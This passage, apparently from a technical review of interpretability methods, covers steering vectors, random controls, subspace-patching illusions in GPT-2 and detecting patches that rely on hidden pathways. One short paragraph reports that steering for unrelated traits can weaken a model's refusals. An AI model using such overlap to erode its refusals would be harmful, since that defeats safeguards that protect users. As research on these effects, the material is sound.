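Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that this shift was smaller than the distance between the outputs under v and under an unrelated random vector of the same length. In Qwen, the ratio was 0.67 to 0.73. But the lengths alone would give a ratio of 0.71, because v is √2 times as far from an unrelated vector of equal length as it is from v plus a perpendicular one. In Llama, the ratios were lower because v moved the scores more than perpendicular vectors did, which suggests v is not interchangeable with them.

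They also compared each difference-in-means vector with the first principal component of the activations. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, yet trait scores for text steered by one vector were within 0.25 standard deviations of those for text steered by the other. This similarity would be striking if both vectors steered strongly. Two vectors that hardly change a trait would also produce similar scores, and the comparison includes no effect size against unsteered text to rule this out.

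The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, so its cosine of −0.54 with the difference-in-means vector, for sentiment in Llama, could equally have been +0.54. With the sign that was used, the part of the principal component along the difference-in-means vector should have pushed sentiment the opposite way. The two vectors' similar scores are then easier to explain if neither vector had much effect.

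The paper's broader warning still holds despite these objections. Many vectors can steer a model in similar ways because they share one effective component, and the model's behaviour alone isn't enough to separate that component from the rest of the vector. But the experiments do not show that nearly any perpendicular vector of the same length can be added without consequences.

### Side effects follow overlap

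Steering towards one concept also shifts the readings of other concepts, as interference does. The shift is small and random when the directions are unrelated, but larger and predictable when they overlap.

*Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) used pairs of opposite words to compute a direction for each of 28 scales, such as kind–cruel and beautiful–ugly. Many pairs of directions had cosines between 0.1 and 0.3, and the cosines correlated at 0.76 with the correlations between the same scales in a survey of human ratings.

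In one experiment, researchers moved a word's embedding along the direction for one scale, such as beauty, by 35% of the embedding's length. They then restored the original length and asked the model to choose between opposite words from a different scale. Moving "winter" toward "beautiful" also made the model more likely to choose "kind" for it. Across Gemma 3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters, this side effect grew in proportion to the cosine between the two scales' directions. In the smallest model, it averaged about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs.

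If a step of 35% of the word vector's length has a cosine of 0.3 with a second direction, it also shifts the activations along that direction by about 10% of the word vector's length. If the two directions were random in 4,096 dimensions, the typical shift would be 0.5%. These side effects are therefore too systematic to be accidents of packing many features into one space.

Whitening the embeddings reduces the overlaps, but it also lowered the average correlation between the model's word scores and human ratings by about 20%. Kozlowski and colleagues conclude that the overlaps carry meaning. Their interventions changed word embeddings at the input, so the proportionality could be weaker in middle layers, where the direction later blocks respond to may differ from the one used to define the concept.

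Overlap can also affect safety. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) found that steering for unrelated traits can weaken a model's refusals, in line with the overlap between the steering vector and the refusal direction.

### Steering through a random nonlinear map

Random projection can also be part of a steering method. Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, propose HiDRA, which maps an activation into a larger space, adds a vector there and maps the result back:

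h ← A⁺σ⁻¹(σ(Ah) + αv)

A is a random Gaussian matrix with, say, 8,192 rows, and A⁺ is its pseudo-inverse, which undoes it. The function σ leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a constant such as 0.7. The vector v is a difference in means computed in the larger space.

Without the nonlinear function σ, A⁺ cancels the random matrix A, and the method reduces to adding the ordinary difference in means. With σ, the averages also reflect differences in spread. Suppose one group of activations has values of 1 and −1 along some direction and the other has 3 and −3. Both groups average 0, so their difference in means is 0. After applying σ, the averages are 0.15 and 0.45.

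Pham and colleagues prove that the larger space can separate such groups better, but the step back can still move an activation away from the intended group. In the same example, if A has the two rows 1 and −1, steering the value 1 towards the wider group with α = 1 gives 0.94, which is further from that group. So the proof doesn't explain why the method should steer better.

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, HiDRA raised a combined score for truth and informativeness from 38.5% to 42.7% in Gemma-2-2B and from 34.9% to 39.1% in Llama-3-8B. Ordinary steering reached at most 40.6% in Gemma and 37.1% in Llama. The test had only about 40 questions, so one answer changes accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points, which is more than the gap between the methods. In HiDRA's best run on Gemma, the share of true answers fell from 70% to 67.5%.

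The multiple-choice results are stronger. In Gemma-2-9B-it, HiDRA suppressed all six tested behaviours more than ordinary steering or steering with sparse autoencoder features did, and it increased five of them more. For example, it lowered the average probability of answers showing hallucination from 0.29 to 0.08, while ordinary steering lowered it to 0.24. The methods used the same values of α, but α measures different things in the original and enlarged spaces, so HiDRA may have moved the activations further. Crediting the nonlinear map would require comparing the methods at equal displacement.

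### What a control has to match

The control should move the activation as far as the real intervention does at every token position. Removing a random direction is too weak a control for an experiment that removes a chosen one, because the component it removes is only about 1/√d as long as the activation. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) instead scales its random vectors to the exact length of the steering step.

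Matching the covariance requires vectors built from real activations. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's averages of randomly paired differences do this, and so does the dolphin decoy. Gaussian vectors with the right covariance may miss the basins around natural activations.

The layer should also be the same, because activation lengths and the number of later blocks both affect the result. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* tested its real, decoy and random directions at all 28 layers with the same set of strengths.

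Finally, researchers should put each random control direction through the same search over settings as the real vector, then compare their best results. Turner and colleagues searched over layers and strengths to find settings that worked. If a researcher tries 50 settings and the scores are independent noise, the best score will be about 2.2 standard deviations above the average.

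## When swapping a subspace gives a false positive

Steering adds a vector the researcher chose in advance, while *activation patching* inserts activations from another run of the same model. The researcher runs the model on a source prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", stores one component's activation, and inserts it while the model runs on a base prompt such as "The Colosseum is in". If the model now outputs "Paris", that component probably matters for recalling the location.

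*Subspace patching* swaps only part of the activation. For a base activation b, a source activation s and a direction v of length 1, the patched activation is

b + ((s − b)·v)v

This gives b the source's component along v and leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that the patch can make the answer follow the source by opening a pathway that the model does not normally use. A change in the answer is therefore not enough to show that the model stores the feature along v and uses it.

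### A two-dimensional example

Suppose a component's activations always have the form (x, 0), where x tracks some concept. The rest of the network reads only the second coordinate, so the output is always 0. The base run has x = −1 and the source run has x = +1.

Let v = (1, 1)/√2. The components of the two activations along v are −1/√2 and 1/√2, so they differ by √2. The patch adds √2 × v = (1, 1) to the base activation (−1, 0), which gives (0, 1). The output moves from 0 to 1, as if the network had used x.

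Patching along the first axis gives (1, 0), and the output stays at 0. Patching along the second axis changes nothing, because both activations are 0 there. Swapping the entire activation also leaves the output at 0. Makelov and colleagues call the first axis *causally disconnected*, because nothing downstream depends on it, and the second *dormant*, because it could affect the output but never varies. The false positive appears only when the patched direction combines the two. Patching along a direction at angle θ from the first axis changes the output by sin 2θ, which is largest at 45° but still 0.34 at 10°.

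The patched activation has length 1, like the two natural ones, so checking its length would not reveal the problem. More generally, *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that such a patch never moves an activation farther than the distance between the two original activations.

### Why wide layers contain such directions

The MLP in a typical transformer expands d numbers to 4d, applies a nonlinear function, then maps the result back to d numbers. That last map discards at least 3d of the 4d dimensions. In GPT-2 small, it maps 3,072 dimensions to 768, so it discards at least 2,304.

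If the residual stream carries a feature, the MLP's hidden activations usually carry it too, including in dimensions that don't affect the MLP's output. Those dimensions supply the disconnected part. The dormant part exists because some combination of hidden neurons can write almost any vector to the residual stream, including one that later layers read. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect false positives in most MLPs between a component that writes a feature and one that reads it, even if the MLP plays no role.

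To test this, they trained a patch on an MLP with random weights and added the resulting change to the real MLP's output in GPT-2 small. This change shifted the model's answers even more than a patch trained on the real MLP did.

Researchers often find directions with *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which uses gradient descent to look for a direction that produces the intended output when patched. The training objective rewards the change in output regardless of how the patch causes it. Like any search over many directions, DAS can succeed without finding what the researcher was looking for.

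### Names in GPT-2 small

Makelov and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, then mention John again and stop just before naming the person he gives something to. The correct completion is "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 output information about whether the repeated name came first or second, which later heads use to pick the other name. The MLP in layer 8 appeared to contribute little.

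They used DAS to find one direction in that MLP and one in the residual stream after layer 8, then patched each between sentences with the names in opposite orders. A successful patch should make the wrong name score higher than the right one. They measured the percentage of the score gap between the two names that the patch removed. At 100%, the two names score equally on average, and above 100%, the wrong name tends to score higher. The test sentences used new names, objects, places and templates.

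| Patch | Gap removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part that the output map reads | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Entire MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| Learned residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part that the later heads read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Entire residual stream activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP direction behaves much like the two-dimensional example. Its effect mostly disappears without the ignored part, and swapping the entire activation slightly strengthens the right answer. The residual stream direction keeps most of its effect in both comparisons. It also has a cosine of 0.78 with the direction to which the later heads' attention is most sensitive, about 22 standard deviations above chance in 768 dimensions.

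The evidence for a false positive is that the effect depends on the ignored part of the MLP direction. Having an ignored part is not suspicious in itself, since a random direction would have 75% of its squared length there, compared with about 42% for the MLP direction.

Experiments on factual recall in the larger GPT-2 XL gave similar results. Patches along single MLP directions could change the output from "Paris" to "Rome", but not after Makelov and colleagues removed the ignored part. This also helps explain why ROME, a method that changes a stored fact by editing one MLP's output weights, can work even in layers that do not seem to store the fact. In layers 20–35, ROME's edits were close to an intervention along one direction, and that intervention had almost no effect without its ignored part. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the fact was stored in that layer.

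### Are these really illusions?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard these directions as part of how networks represent information. Natural activations vary in directions that the next layer ignores, so a faithful direction will usually have an ignored part too. A test that removes that part might reject good explanations.

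Wu and colleagues use a toy network from the original paper that turns a number x into (x, 0, x), then outputs twice the second coordinate plus the third. The third coordinate carries the signal, so patching it from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. They split the direction (0, 0, 1) into a part that doesn't affect the output, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a part that does, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Using only the part that affects the output, they get an output of 1.8, a loss of 80% of the effect.

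This loss arises because they do not rescale the second part to length 1, although they note that Makelov and colleagues' code does. Rescaling removes the loss, whereas they say it would increase it. The rescaled direction is (0, 2, 1)/√5, and patching along it gives 5. In general, if two activations differ exactly along v, the rescaled test keeps the full effect. The toy network is still a poor place to try the test because its output depends on only one direction. The supposedly illusory direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 has the same rescaled part, so it passes too.

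Wu and colleagues also interpret the 4.2% of flipped answers as a failure to find any relevant structure. They object that the score-gap measure can reach 50% when the model's probability for the right name falls only from 0.505 to 0.5025. That is possible, but GPT-2 small normally favours the right name by about 33 to 1. Removing 46.7% of the score gap reduces this to roughly 6 to 1, which is a substantial effect for one direction in one component.

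The criticism of the factual recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. In a space of thousands of dimensions, we can learn little from such a fit about how the model recalls facts in general. But this also supports their original warning that a successful patch can be weak evidence.

Both sides accept the algebra and find that the residual stream after layer 8 carries the name order, but they disagree about how to describe the MLP. In the two-dimensional example, patching along (1, −1)/√2 moves the output to −1, so one could say that the component contains two signals that always cancel, or that it contains no signal the network uses. Makelov and colleagues prefer the second description because the first would imply cancelling signals in very many MLPs. The random-weight experiment supports their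 view, since training cannot have put a signal into random weights. However, the patch's success may be enough for a claim about what one can control.

### Flexible maps fit almost any algorithm

DAS normally rotates the activation, swaps some of the rotated coordinates and rotates the result back. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) replaces the rotation with an arbitrary invertible function, called an alignment map. The usual score is *interchange accuracy*, the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer a proposed algorithm predicts.

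They prove that, with no limit on the map's complexity, this approach can align any algorithm with any network under five conditions:

- the set of possible inputs is countable
- different inputs always produce different activations
- every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output
- the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order
- the network solves the task.

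The result is possible because each activation identifies its input. A sufficiently complex map can therefore work like a lookup table, matching each input to an activation that produces the required answer. Sutter and colleagues describe this as extreme overfitting.

Trained maps can come close to this. On the same kind of name task, a nonlinear map reached nearly 100% interchange accuracy in Pythia-410M at every stage of the model's training, including at the start, when its weights were random. The model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. Accuracy was low on test sentences with names absent from the map's training data, so the map had not found a general mechanism.

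Linear maps followed the model's own performance more closely, although they sometimes scored higher than the model. Requiring linear maps may exclude little that matters, since *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable nonlinearly. But requiring linearity does not prevent every false positive, because the one in GPT-2's MLP used a single direction.

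### Activations that natural inputs never produce

A patched activation combines parts of two natural ones, and that combination may never occur naturally. Suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han et al., 2025) proves that swapping coordinates can produce points outside nearly every shape except a box aligned with the axes. The paper also measures the shifts away from natural activations caused by DAS, difference-in-means vectors and sparse autoencoder reconstructions.

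Such a shift is harmless for many claims if it doesn't affect later layers, but it is a problem if it activates a hidden pathway. In one of Grant and colleagues' examples, class A has activations (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B has (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). One neuron computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄), which is 0 for all four. Adding the difference in means, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the first class B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). This raises the neuron's output to 0.5, and the network switches its answer to A solely because of this neuron, which natural class A inputs never activate.

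Distance from natural activations is an unreliable way to detect these false positives. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score responses, flags a patched activation if its distance from the mean after whitening exceeds 2. But whitened activations in d dimensions typically have length √d, or 64 when d = 4,096. At that width, the threshold would flag almost every natural activation too.

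Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested detection methods by planting hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every benchmark prompt, and the researchers switched them off to find out which patches had depended on them. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", patches that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to lie closer to natural activations than genuine successes did. Two distance measures identified these false successes with AUROCs of 0.21–0.46, where guessing gives 0.5.

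DAS readily found the planted pathways. In three of the four designs, these pathways accounted for most of the decision in 81–100% of DAS's successes on this task. The share was only 6–25% in the fourth design, which kept every affected neuron within its natural range. These figures show how an optimiser behaves when a shortcut exists, so they can't be used to estimate how often trained models contain one.

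In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended heavily on later neurons leaving their natural range. This leaves open how common false positives are, because the same measure detected 80–94% of the planted cases in the first three designs but at most 2.6% in the fourth. Another reason is that Liu and Chen patched the residual stream, whereas Makelov and colleagues expect most false positives inside MLPs.

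The one exception came when Liu and Chen barred DAS in Qwen2.5-7B from using the main principal component and the direction it had found before. On a grammar task, 49 of its 154 remaining successes depended on neurons with activations outside their natural range. Liu and Chen treat these cases as candidates for hidden pathways, because nobody knows the true mechanism.

### Checks on a successful patch

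Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for subspaces in the residual stream instead of inside an MLP. Everything that earlier layers contribute at a token passes through the stream, so no earlier component can bypass the patch at that position. They also checked which components write to the learned direction on ordinary inputs, and found that only the attention heads already known to carry the name order wrote different values for the two orders. If no component writes values along a direction that vary with the concept, a successful patch along it is suspect.

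Patching the entire activation at the same place is a useful comparison, but it can miss real signals that cancel or that other components back up. It can also show that a genuine direction has an exaggerated effect. *Whose Effect Is It?* notes that even the validated residual stream direction had a larger effect (140.7%) than the whole activation (123.6%).

The chance level for a learned patch is how well the same search, with the same kind of map, does on a network with random weights. The patches from both searches need to be tested on new examples that differ in relevant ways, such as having different names. As with steering vectors, success would not show which direction the model itself uses.

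Researchers can also check the layers after the patch. Liu and Chen reran each patched model while keeping later MLP neurons within the ranges they take in natural runs with the same answer. If this sharply reduces the model's preference for that answer, the patch probably relied on unusual activity. This test had an AUROC of 0.82–1.00 for the first three planted designs, but only 0.39–0.70 for the fourth in the three larger models.

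Penalizing unnatural downstream activity during DAS's training helped in GPT-2 small. On the "he" or "she" task, the share of successes that relied mainly on the first three kinds of planted pathway fell from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when Liu and Chen barred DAS from the genuine directions, at least 92% of its remaining successes relied on the planted pathways even with the penalty.
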